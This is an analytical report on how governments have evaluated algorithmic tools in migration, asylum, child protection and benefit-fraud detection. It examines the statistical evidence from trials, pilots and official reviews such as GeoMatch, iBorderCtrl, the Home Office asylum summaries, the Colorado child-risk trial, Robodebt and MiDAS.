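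According to a footnote in the lab's technical report, the projected savings fall from €5.3 million to €4.5 million without religion and ethnicity as predictors. The agency could drop both and keep 85% of the projected benefit, although country of origin and language would still act as proxies for them. Even a large employment gain would not settle whether it is fair or lawful to place people on the basis of these characteristics.

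According to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, the agency intends to roll out GeoMatch on a large scale. J-PAL's *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration*, a page from a research network that supports randomised trials, describes a more cautious plan, in which the agency would adopt the tool only if a Dutch trial succeeds. The Swiss trial showed that GeoMatch can do better than random placement. It may be harder to improve on placement in the Netherlands, where staff have interviewed refugees since 2016 and tried to place them in regions where they have good prospects of work or education.

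## Border and asylum tools: accuracy and time saved without an outcome test

The Swiss government could test GeoMatch because a register, based on employers' reports, shows who has a job. No register shows whether a traveller lied at the border or whether an asylum seeker without papers really comes from Syria. Authorities that use tools for such questions have mostly reported how accurate the tools were in tests or how many minutes they saved staff.

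### A lie detector and 32 volunteers

The EU funded iBorderCtrl, a project to screen travellers before they reached the border. An animated border guard would interview them by webcam while software scored their faces for signs of lying. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018), a conference paper by the developers, describes an early test of it.

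The software tracks 38 details of the face, such as whether the left eye is half closed, and scores each second of video from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive). An answer counts as a lie if its average score is 0.05 or more. In the test, 32 volunteers packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions presented with a still picture of a guard. Fifteen told the truth, and the other 17 had false identities and a forbidden item in the suitcase, such as soap powder standing in for drugs.

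The software was correct about 97% of the time when it had trained on other moments from the same people's interviews. To test it on new people, the team held back one honest volunteer and one liar, trained it on the other 30, and did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. Accuracy fell to 76% for honest volunteers and 74% for liars. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a border system, which mostly assesses people who weren't in its training data.

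The results are also very uncertain. Accuracy for individual liars ranged from 10% to 100%. Treating the nine results as independent gives a 95% interval for the average of about 47% to 100%, so the software may have done no better on liars than a coin toss. The team had set out to test whether the software beat chance by a statistically significant margin, but did not report a significance test.

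Even lie-detection software that was reliably 75% accurate would be of little use at a border. If 100 of every 100,000 travellers were lying, it would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag about 25,000 honest people. Real travellers also differ from volunteers who lie on instruction and have nothing to lose. Smugglers might be easier to detect than these volunteers, but honest travellers might also look more nervous.

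The project planned trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, according to SecurityBrief UK's *EU to roll out digital lie detectors at border security checkpoints* (2018). When a reporter from The Intercept (2019) tried the system, it produced a false positive, which is unsurprising at these accuracy rates and adds little evidence about them. The project's spokesperson declined to answer The Intercept's questions.

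Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency for the iBorderCtrl project's documents. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour, but let the agency withhold some material to protect the developers' commercial interests. He lost his appeal in 2023. The published accuracy figures are much too weak to justify using iBorderCtrl on travellers, though they don't prove that it could never have worked.

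### Guessing a country from a dialect

Germany's asylum office, the BAMF, has used dialect recognition since 2017, mainly for applicants without valid identity papers. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) describes how it works. The applicant describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes, and the software returns probabilities, such as 85% Gulf Arabic and 10% Levantine. If these don't fit the applicant's story, the interviewer can ask more pointed questions.

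In August 2022, the German government gave members of parliament recognition rates for the migration office's dialect recognition software in a written answer, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. The rates were about 85% for Arabic dialects, 78% for Pashto and 73% for Persian and Dari. The members had asked for error rates, but the government replied that there was no error rate in that sense because a result only indicates origin and does not prove it. An indication can still be wrong, and an 85% recognition rate means that the software missed the right dialect in about 15% of tests.

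Those errors matter because most applicants probably tell the truth. In 2021 the software's report failed to support the applicant's account in 22.5% of cases. If the software wrongly contradicts 15% of true accounts and correctly contradicts 85% of false ones, and x is the share of false accounts, then 0.15(1 − x) + 0.85x = 0.225, so x is about 11%. About six in ten of the unsupportive reports would then be about applicants who told the truth.

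The real error rate must vary between groups, however. Only 4.5% of reports on Moroccans were unsupportive in 2021, so the software can't have been wrong about 15% of truthful Moroccans. For Yemenis, the share jumped from 9% in 2021 to 72% in the first half of 2022. Even if the groups were as small as the percentages allow, 23 and 18 people, the jump is very unlikely to be due to chance. Many more people may have begun to claim falsely that they were Yemeni, or the software, which the BAMF had retrained in 2021, may have got worse at recognising how Yemenis speak. The government's figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

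One aim of the software, according to an internal instruction (FragDenStaat's *Dienstanweisung für das AVS Sprachbiometrie*), is to make asylum decisions more valid. Testing whether it does would require comparing decisions made with and without its reports. According to a records request by Ozkul (2022), *BAMF's use of Language and Dialect Identification*, the BAMF expected evaluation results in the second quarter of 2018. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the software in 2024, but as of June 2026 nobody had published the results. The BAMF stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023, nine months after adding that language. The software had cost about €4 million by August 2022.

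### Minutes saved on asylum cases

Britain's Home Office has tested two tools based on language models. One summarises the transcript of an asylum interview, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other finds and summarises policy information about the applicant's country. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the summaries saved 23 minutes per case and the policy search saved 37.

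These figures are better evidence than a user survey because both pilots had comparison groups. The summary pilot included 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, and the search pilot included 270 with the tool and 214 without. But the evaluation doesn't mention randomisation, and the comparison group for the summaries had only 15 caseworkers in each phase, so a few slow readers could have produced much of the difference. Caseworkers also recorded their own times, and those with the tool knew they were testing it. The evaluation gives no confidence intervals.

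Specialists checked every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested the tool combined with human checking, without which caseworkers would also receive the faulty summaries. If the 23-minute saving excludes the removed cases, the average saving across all cases was about 21 minutes, before subtracting the specialists' time.

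Home Office reviewers used the department's quality-assurance system to check a sample of decisions from each group and found that a "similar" proportion were sound. The evaluation doesn't report the proportions or the number of decisions reviewed. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 cases logged in the summary pilot, and 80% of decisions made without the tool were sound, the share of sound decisions would have had to fall by about 13 percentage points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The evaluation's conclusion that the summaries "did not impact on decision quality" is therefore much too strong.

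The time saved also casts some doubt on the department's assurance that the summaries don't replace any part of the process. Caseworkers saved 23 minutes, or 32% of the time they spent on the transcript, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. Knowing the outline of a case may help them read faster, but they may also be skipping passages that the summary left out, and those could include a detail on which the claim depends.

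The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full roll-out and evaluating them again afterwards. By November 2025, all asylum caseworkers had access to the policy search, and the department planned to roll out the summaries in the new year, according to a written answer to Parliament (Home Office, *Asylum*, 2025). When asked about the merits of AI in March 2026, the minister cited the same time savings of 23 and 37 minutes from the 2024 pilots (Home Office, *Asylum*, 2026). Those savings are plausible, but nobody has shown whether decisions made with the tools are as good as those made without them.

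### The American detention score

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk score since 2012 to recommend whether to detain people while it tries to deport them. Officials presented the score as a way to reserve detention for people who were dangerous or likely to abscond. Outside researchers Evans and Koulish needed more than six years of records requests and litigation to obtain its rules, which they published in *Manipulating Risk* (2020).

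The tool adds up points separately for danger and for flight risk. In the first version, having a spouse or child with US citizenship took two points off the flight score, a lawyer took off one, and the lack of a stable address added two. People needed a score of −5 or less to be rated a low flight risk. The tool recommended release only for people who scored low on both measures and left many medium-risk cases to a supervisor.

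*Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021), a later article by the same researchers, reports that up to the end of 2013 only 1.2% of people scored low on both measures, but ICE released 10.4%, largely because of supervisors' decisions in medium-risk cases. In January 2014 ICE changed the rules, partly to match the decisions officers were already making and so reduce overrides. Fewer overrides would not show that the tool had improved, because a tool adjusted to copy officers will agree with them even when they are wrong.

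Koulish and Evans write that the new rules should have led to release recommendations for more than 17% of people, about twice the 8.0% whom ICE released. Their table doesn't seem to support this. The new rules recommended release for people with a low danger score and a low or medium flight score, who were 8.5% of the people in the table. The 17% apparently comes from swapping the two scores, which counts people with medium danger and low flight risk, whom the rules left to a supervisor. Swapping them would also imply that low danger scores became much more common just after ICE made them harder to get. This weakens the evidence that officers were defying the tool in that period, although similar totals don't mean that officers released the same people the tool recommended for release.

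ICE removed its risk assessment tool's option to recommend bond in 2015 and its option to recommend release in June 2017. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, treated the sudden 2017 change as a quasi-experiment and found that it cut releases from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The tool evidently influenced officers, even though they made the final decision.

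A tool that can't recommend release has failed as a way to limit detention to risky people. The released records show no test of whether its scores ever predicted danger or flight. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors and received none. In *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), the DHS inspector general called the tool "not effective in determining which aliens to release", but this was an inspection without a comparison group.

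ICE also lacked good data on who absconded. It reported that the share of people who absconded from its supervised-release programme fell from 10.8% in 2010 to 4.9% in 2012. But in 2011 it began ending supervision early for many people who were complying, and it counted only those who absconded while still in the programme. The rate could therefore have fallen even if just as many people eventually absconded.

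### Why migration agencies rarely run trials

Secrecy makes independent evaluation difficult. ICE first told Evans and Koulish that it had no records describing how its score worked, and Computing reported that the Home Office refused to release its equality assessment of the summary tool. Agencies have a reasonable argument for hiding some details of a lie detector or a dialect test, since people could learn to beat it, but publishing error rates wouldn't help anyone do that.

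The people affected are also badly placed to demand evidence. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports that applicants are not told when caseworkers use the AI tools on their claims. ICE kept its scores from migrants and from the immigration judges who reviewed their detention. In Germany, no court cases about the dialect software were pending in June 2026. However, according to a legal opinion, the British tools create new text for caseworkers to consider instead of just organising the evidence. EIN, an immigration-law information service, reports that those who wrote the opinion think it could help applicants challenge decisions.

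The hardest problem is that nobody agrees on how to tell whether a decision was correct. Officials rarely learn the truth about an applicant's past, and appeals reveal only some mistakes, because people who have been granted asylum don't appeal. Without a better standard, inspectors may instead check whether staff followed the tool's recommendations. HSToday describes a later inspection of ICE that criticised officers for failing to justify releases that went against the tool's recommendations, but did not establish whether those recommendations were right.

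### A feasible trial of the summaries

These obstacles would not prevent a trial of the British summaries. After each interview, a computer could decide at random whether the caseworker receives a summary. Each caseworker would handle both kinds of case, so fast readers couldn't end up in one group. The trial should use summaries as caseworkers would receive them in practice, including faulty ones, and count the time of anyone who checks them. The case-management system could record the time spent so caseworkers wouldn't have to.

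Experienced reviewers would then read the full transcript and the decision without knowing whether the caseworker had a summary. They would note any important facts the caseworker missed and whether the evidence supported the decision. They should review grants as well as refusals, and two people should independently review some cases to measure how often they disagree. Reviewers' own biases would mostly affect both groups equally.

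The trial should also follow appeals, which provide a judgement from outside the Home Office. The fair comparison is the number of overturned refusals per 1,000 cases in each group, counting all cases, whether or not they reached appeal. The success rate among appeals alone could mislead, because the summaries might change who is refused.

Measuring quality takes far more cases than measuring time. If reading times have a standard deviation of 45 minutes, about 60 cases per group are enough to detect a 23-minute saving with 80% power. Detecting a rise in serious errors from 10% to 13% takes about 1,800 per group. Reviewing that many cases would be a lot of work, but they are a small share of the asylum claims Britain decides in a year. The department could still run such a trial after a full roll-out by withholding summaries from a random tenth of cases and having reviewers compare those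 with a sample of the rest.

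## Child protection scores: trials that found benefits

Trials in Larimer County, Colorado, and Northampton County, Pennsylvania, randomly varied whether child protection staff saw a computer-generated risk score for a family, and both found benefits. The Colorado result is especially useful because its main outcomes came from hospital records, which the child protection agency did not write. The Home Office could run the same kind of trial on its asylum summaries.

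### From a phone call to a score

American child protection agencies get about four million calls a year reporting possible abuse or neglect. They can't visit every family, so staff decide within a few minutes whether to "screen in" a report for investigation or screen it out. Many screened-out families never learn that anyone called. Mistakes are common. Grimon and Mills calculate in *Better Together* (2025), their paper on the Colorado trial, that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

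Staff can look up a family's history, but the records may be long and disorganised, so the score condenses them into one number. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at a research centre in New Zealand built the Colorado version from about 500,000 records of children reported across the state between 2010 and 2014. The model predicts whether the agency will place a child in foster care within two years. It uses several hundred facts about the household, mostly its past contact with child protection, and leaves out race, ethnicity and disability.

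The developers used a method called LASSO, which gives each fact a weight w and chooses the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so facts that add little to the prediction get a weight of zero and drop out of the model. If one of two children later enters foster care and the other doesn't, the Colorado model ranks the child who enters care as riskier 76% of the time.

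The software then sorts its predictions into 20 bands of equal size, from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. Risk rises most steeply near the top of the scale. A child who scores 1 has less than a 0.5% chance of removal within two years, compared with 14% for a child who scores 15 and 48% for a child who scores 20.

The score is not based on the content of the new report. A clear allegation of sexual abuse in a family with no history may get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. A family with a long history may score 20 when the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse.

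Removal is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it is a decision by the child protection system. If an agency has been too quick to remove children from certain kinds of family, the model will predict more removals for those families. Grimon and Mills checked the scores against hospital records that the developers had not used. Among children whose scores staff couldn't see, those with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment, and this held across the main racial groups.

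### Colorado: less harm without following the score

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Each weekday morning, teams of about six social workers discussed the new reports and agreed which families to investigate. The software randomly assigned each mother to one of two groups, and her children stayed in that group if someone reported them again. The teams saw scores for families in one group and a screen without scores for families in the other. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where they could see it, unlike the employment caseworkers, who largely ignored their tool's recommendations.

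The best-known result is a 29% fall in hospital visits for injuries, from 0.21 per child to 0.15, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 51%. It excludes children reported after October 2021, whom the researchers could follow for only a few months. They had not registered that exclusion in advance, and the February 2026 version of their paper uses the full sample, which gives a 21% fall. The p-value is 0.068, which implies a 95% interval from a 44% fall to a 2% rise. The 21% figure is safer to quote, though the true effect may be larger, because staff began seeing scores for control families too when the trial ended, which would dilute the difference.

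Grimon and Mills prefer a broader measure, a "harm index" that averages six kinds of hospital visit: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or alcohol, assaults and self-harm, and diagnosed maltreatment. They put each on a common scale, so that rare events count as much as common ones. With the score, the index was 0.050 standard deviations lower (0.001 to 0.099). The researchers had registered the outcomes but not the index, and an earlier version combined five outcomes instead of six. The choice of outcomes can matter when a result is so close to the threshold for statistical significance. Reassuringly, the two versions gave almost the same estimate when the researchers used children with longer follow-up.

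Most strikingly, 60% fewer children were in the worst 1% of the index, a group that included most of those with diagnosed maltreatment. The researchers had not registered that analysis either. They also checked whether frightened parents had stopped taking children to hospital. This is unlikely, because visits for cancer and COVID did not change, and neither did less urgent visits. The trial is good evidence that the score reduced harm, but it doesn't establish by how much.

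Staff investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and children with high scores were hardly more likely to get a visit than children with low ones. Many high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent investigation. Staff therefore did not get this result by following the scores, but they did choose different families when they had the tool. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on 11% of the children they visited when the screening team had used the tool, and on 6% when it had not.

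Grimon and Mills think that with the score, workers didn't have to piece together a family's past and could concentrate on the new allegation. When teams had scores, their notes were more likely to mention siblings or custody and to distinguish new events from old ones, by about four percentage points each. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Their explanation is plausible, but the researchers can't rule out that any reminder to consider the family's history would have worked as well. A third group that saw a reminder but no score would have tested that.

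The explanation also requires investigations to be very effective. Staff screened out seven in ten children, and those children's later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool. Random assignment gave both groups the same risk at the start, so the three in ten whom staff investigated with the tool must have begun with about 0.14 standard deviations more risk than those investigated without it (0.06 × 0.7 / 0.3). For overall harm to fall by 0.05, investigations and the help that followed had to prevent all of that extra harm and a little more. For comparison, children whom the agency removed to foster care during the trial had a harm index only 0.46 higher than the others. The margins of error are easily wide enough to allow for a smaller effect.

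The tool cost $250,000 to build and $15,000 a year to maintain. An earlier version of the paper valued the tool's benefits at $5 million. It counted each of about 20 children kept out of the worst 1% as a prevented case of maltreatment, worth $250,000. This assumption is generous, but preventing two cases would have covered the tool's cost.

Neither economist built the tool, but its developers handled the randomisation and led the research programme that supported the trial. A coding error by the developers made some assignments depend on the number of siblings, and the analysis corrects for this. The economists dropped 544 children whose cases went to overflow teams that did not consult the tool. This is defensible if cases from both groups were equally likely to go to those teams, but it departs from a strict intention-to-treat analysis.

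### Northampton: acting on the score

In Northampton County, staff acted on the score much more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

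The Colorado teams apparently used the score to think better about the rest of the case, so even a fairly rough score might have helped them. Northampton's benefit depends more on how well the score identifies children whom placement or services will help, and those are not necessarily the children at highest risk.

Northampton's agency also took more children from their parents, whereas Colorado's reduced harm without investigating more people. Whether Northampton's gain was worth the extra removals depends on how many it took to prevent each later report, and on how the children fared in care.

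Later reports are a weaker measure of safety than hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives in the home that someone reported, so reports about that home may fall even if the placement did not help the child. Reports could also rise without any increase in harm, because families who receive services meet more professionals who must report their suspicions. Linking the trial to hospital records, as in Colorado, would help show whether children were safer.

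Acting on scores can also make them look more accurate, as with arrests of people on Chicago's list. A model that predicts removals will be right more often if staff remove more high-scoring children.

### Smaller effects in two other counties

Researchers also ran a trial in Douglas County, Colorado, which had an earlier version of the tool. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman found that scores cut the time staff spent on each report by about 5%, according to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Staff relied on the scores less when they had good information from other sources.

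That trial could provide little evidence about long-term harm because it randomised teams and days instead of families, so a family was assigned again each time someone reported it. With even odds, staff would have seen a score for half of the control families that were reported a second time. Families in the Larimer trial stayed in the same group, so Grimon and Mills could follow the effects for months.

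In a large county in the western United States, a technical fault meant that the case-management system could display scores in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 to compare how decisions changed in the two sets of meetings. With scores, staff investigated fewer low-risk families and assigned more of those they did investigate to a less intrusive track. Decisions about higher-risk families did not change. The effects were small and occurred mostly in the early months.

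This difference-in-differences design assumes parallel trends, which is reasonable for meetings in the same agency unless managers began sending different kinds of cases to the morning meetings. The main results concern decisions, so they don't show whether children became safer. Still, sparing low-risk families an investigation is a benefit if no child comes to harm as a result. Vaithianathan has built several of these tools, so her name on such a modest result makes it more credible.

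The Colorado trial's estimates are averages for a tool that was new to the staff. Given the fading, an agency that uses such a tool for ten years may get less benefit than the trial found.

### Allegheny County and the evaluation it commissioned

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, the first automated model of this kind in American child protection. The first version used 800 facts about families in nearly 77,000 referrals, including data from other county services. It predicted children's removal from home and new reports to the county. The county later stopped predicting new reports because a family can be reported many times without serious abuse.

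The Allegheny tool's scores can set the default decision as well as inform it. Under rules the county described in 2024, a score of 18 or more makes investigation the default if there is a child under 16 in the home. A score of 12 or less makes screening out the default if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default, and in early data they overrode about a quarter of the default investigations. State law requires an investigation of the more serious abuse reports whatever the score, so the tool affects only the rest, mainly allegations of neglect.

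The county's stated aims are to miss fewer children in danger, investigate fewer families unnecessarily and make screeners' decisions more consistent. It commissioned an evaluation from Stanford. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 reported afterwards, mostly by projecting earlier trends forward.

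The evaluators counted an investigation as correct if the agency took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. The share of correct investigations rose when the agency started using the tool, but part of the gain later faded. Decisions to screen children out may have become slightly less accurate, with a few more of these children reported again within 60 days. The investigation rate had been declining before the agency started using the tool, and then it stopped declining. Consistency did not change significantly among 11 screeners who handled many cases both before and after the change.

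These results clearly support only one of the county's aims, since more of its investigations seemed justified. The possible loss of accuracy for screened-out children may not be due to the tool. It was mostly among children aged four to six, and the county had just stopped requiring a home visit for that age group before screening out a report. The improvement in investigations may not be due to the tool either, because the evaluation measures the combined effect of the tool and the accompanying policy changes. With only 11 screeners, the study could also have missed a real improvement in consistency.

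The county's 2024 summary does not cite this evaluation and relies instead on a 2023 follow-up by the same two researchers. That is reasonable, since the newer data cover more years of use, but the summary lists consistency as an aim and gives no result for it.

The county was more careful with another mixed result. The 2023 follow-up found that the agency opened 20% fewer cases among the reports that the tool could affect. Case openings fell by a similar amount among the abuse reports that staff must investigate regardless of the tool, so something else was probably responsible. The county called the evidence on case openings inconclusive.

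The county was less careful in its overall assessment, where it wrote that the tool had "improved decision making and outcomes". About a page later, it listed evaluating the tool's effect on child safety as a future task, so it had claimed better outcomes before measuring the most important one.

The summary contains good evidence that screeners don't follow scores blindly. In the tool's first year, a fault made it display some wrong scores. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they couldn't see, better than the wrong ones on their screens. This also means that screeners already had part of the information the score was supposed to provide, so the score probably added less than its accuracy suggests.

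### Did the scores widen racial gaps?

Critics have long worried that models trained on past decisions would repeat past discrimination. The Associated Press reported possible bias in Allegheny's tool in 2022, and the Justice Department was reportedly scrutinising it in 2023, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). The county replied that the tool seemed to have reduced racial disparities.

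Most of the later evidence supports the county. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that before Allegheny introduced the tool, its staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Among children with the same risk score, the gap was 6 points. After the tool was introduced, both gaps narrowed by about 3 points, and the gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or about half. Using reports that staff must always investigate as a comparison group gave similar results for removals.

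Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, while Rittenhouse is an economist at the University of Texas. Their published results work out to a reduction in the gap of about 30% for investigations and 48% for removals. The county's 2024 summary, which drew on an earlier draft, gave larger reductions of 46% and 73%, though the two versions may not define the gaps in exactly the same way.

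The 2019 Stanford evaluation was less favourable. It found that the tool and its accompanying policies did more to halt the decline in investigations for Black children than for white children, and that the gain in accuracy faded faster for Black children. But the Stanford researchers' follow-up found that the gap in investigations between the two groups had narrowed by 32%. The county changed the model and the rules over those years, so the early version may have done less for equality than the later one.

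An agency could narrow the gap by needlessly investigating more white families, which wouldn't make its decisions fairer. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore used later removals to measure both needless investigations and missed cases. Both errors became less common for Black and white children, though this measure can't detect bias in the removals themselves.

The two trials also offer some reassurance about racial disparities. The Northampton trial found no evidence that the score widened them. In Colorado, staff who were given scores investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and the racial gap in later harm halved. But only 3.6% of the children in the Colorado trial were Black, or roughly 170 across both groups, so the result is weak evidence about a city like Pittsburgh.

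Income may be a bigger concern than race. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a 2024 study by Eiermann, which used aggregate data from 121 counties to examine scores used after the decision to investigate. Racial gaps narrowed there too, but interventions for poorer families may have increased, and later maltreatment did not clearly fall. Grimon and Mills estimated that the tool they studied would have widened gaps in investigation for low-income and Hispanic children if it had made the decisions alone, and that staff prevented this. Eiermann's study doesn't overturn the trials, because agencies choose whether to adopt such tools and county totals can obscure a modest benefit, but it is a reason to doubt that every county would get Colorado's result.

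### Where a 23% fall in deaths came from

The federal Administration for Children and Families is encouraging states to adopt these tools and has awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to pilot them. Its *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) cites trials and quasi-experiments as evidence that the tools have "the potential" to improve child safety.

Some of the tools' supporters make stronger claims. In *Recognize*, a paper for the think tank Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), Brodsky (2026) reports a 23% reduction in children's deaths and near-deaths and a fall of about 20% in repeat reports. The PDF attributes these results to Los Angeles County, but the same sentence in the web version on FREOPP's site attributes them to Allegheny County.

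The claim almost certainly refers to Los Angeles. The PDF links it to slides on the Los Angeles county website dated 4 September 2024. Both versions of the paper later list improved safety and fewer repeat reports among the Los Angeles findings, and neither mentions deaths when describing Allegheny. Allegheny's summary, published in April 2024, reports no fall in deaths.

The day after the date on the slides, the Los Angeles child protection department announced "significant improvements in child safety" in three pilot offices between August 2021 and December 2023. Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) says the analysis covered deaths, near-deaths and repeat reports, but does not give the 23% figure, the number of deaths or any comparison group. On this evidence, the 23% is a deployer's unconfirmed figure and is not comparable to the results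 of the Colorado trial.

Even a correct count would not isolate the effect of the score. Los Angeles County DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022) explains that the model came with extra support for high-stakes investigations and was never meant to be used alone. According to the department's *Child abuse risk analysis tool flags families that need enhanced social services*, it did its analysis with the Children's Data Network, the research group that had led the model's development. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022) document the model in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification*, so some of the same researchers worked on both this tool and Allegheny's.

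Deaths and near-deaths are also so rare that chance alone can change their number by a large percentage. If the three offices had 26 such cases in one period and 20 in the next, a fall of 23%, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time. Detecting a true 23% fall with 80% power takes about 260 cases in the comparison group. Repeat reports are much more common, so the 20% fall in those would be easier to test if the county published its counts for the pilot offices and the other offices.

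Based on these results, the county decided to keep the tool permanently and extend it to three more offices. Brodsky reports that it has since expanded countywide. An unsigned *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* in the files of North Carolina's legislature also says that early users have reported fewer deaths, but it gives no place, number or source.

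## Benefit fraud detection and jobseeker profiling: savings counted before errors

Benefit agencies usually report the success of their fraud tools as money saved. If they base that figure on the number of people a tool flagged or the debts it calculated, false flags and inflated debts make it larger.

### How £1.6 million becomes £6.5 million

Suppose an agency runs a tool on 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. The tool catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 1,600 fraudulent claims and 4,900 legitimate ones, 6,500 in all. If the agency counts £1,000 in savings for each flagged claim, it reports £6.5 million, of which only £1.6 million comes from fraudulent claims.

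The tool is right about 94.7% of all claims, which sounds impressive until one notices that a tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 98%. Most of the people it flags are innocent because innocent claimants outnumber guilty ones by 49 to 1. If p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, d the share of frauds the tool catches and f the share of other claims it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

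pd / (pd + (1 − p)f) = 0.016 / 0.065, or about 25%

Catching every fraud would raise this only to 29%. Cutting the false flags from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%.

An agency that checks each flag before it asks for money will find most of the 4,900 mistakes itself, though the checks take some staff time and cause claimants some worry. In Australia and Michigan, agencies often treated the computer's result as a debt or a finding of fraud and left people to prove it wrong.

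### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and looked for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University explains in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that, for many people, the scheme averaged their income evenly over a year and based a debt on the difference between that average and the income they had reported while on benefits.

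If a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly reports no income, and then earns A$26,000 over the other 13, averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the computer calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits seldom have.

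Australia's 2015 budget counted on saving about A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures that included the Robodebt scheme. The royal commission into the scheme later found that the proposal put to cabinet was misleading, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The proposal did not tell ministers about the plan to use income averaging, on which the projected savings depended.

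The government never collected much of the money, and it had to repay what it did collect. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to the "unreality" of the projected savings and sets them against the costs of running the scheme, trying to repair it, settling the class action and cancelling the debts.

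The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous cases during those years. The royal commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

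### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan spent $52 million on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), designed to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review from unemployment claims, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). The system failed on a large scale between October 2013 and August 2015.

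The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from the state's first review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). In the larger final review, the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of another 22,589 that the computer had started and an investigator had then handled (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Together that is about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases reviewed.

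The lower error rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human review helped, but the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. Even with an investigator, the error rate was 44%, which is poor for a safeguard.

These figures count false findings of fraud, not false findings of overpayment. The agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. This is the agency's own account of its mistakes, but it is plausible because unemployment rules are complicated. The distinction mattered a great deal to claimants because a fraud finding added a penalty to the repayment. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

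An agency that judged its accuracy by successful appeals would have missed most of the people it had wrongly accused. The final review covered people who had not appealed, and only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total, had been through an appeal.

Tribunals, a court and a royal commission exposed the failure of Robodebt in Australia. In Michigan, state auditors, reporters and a review that the state unemployment agency conducted with the US Department of Labor exposed the failure of MiDAS. No trial of either system did so. The auditors' report of April 2016 found that the Michigan agency needed to better explain to people why it had accused them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Sweden's social insurance agency also suspended a fraud model after journalists and the data protection authority had investigated it,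 as Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports.

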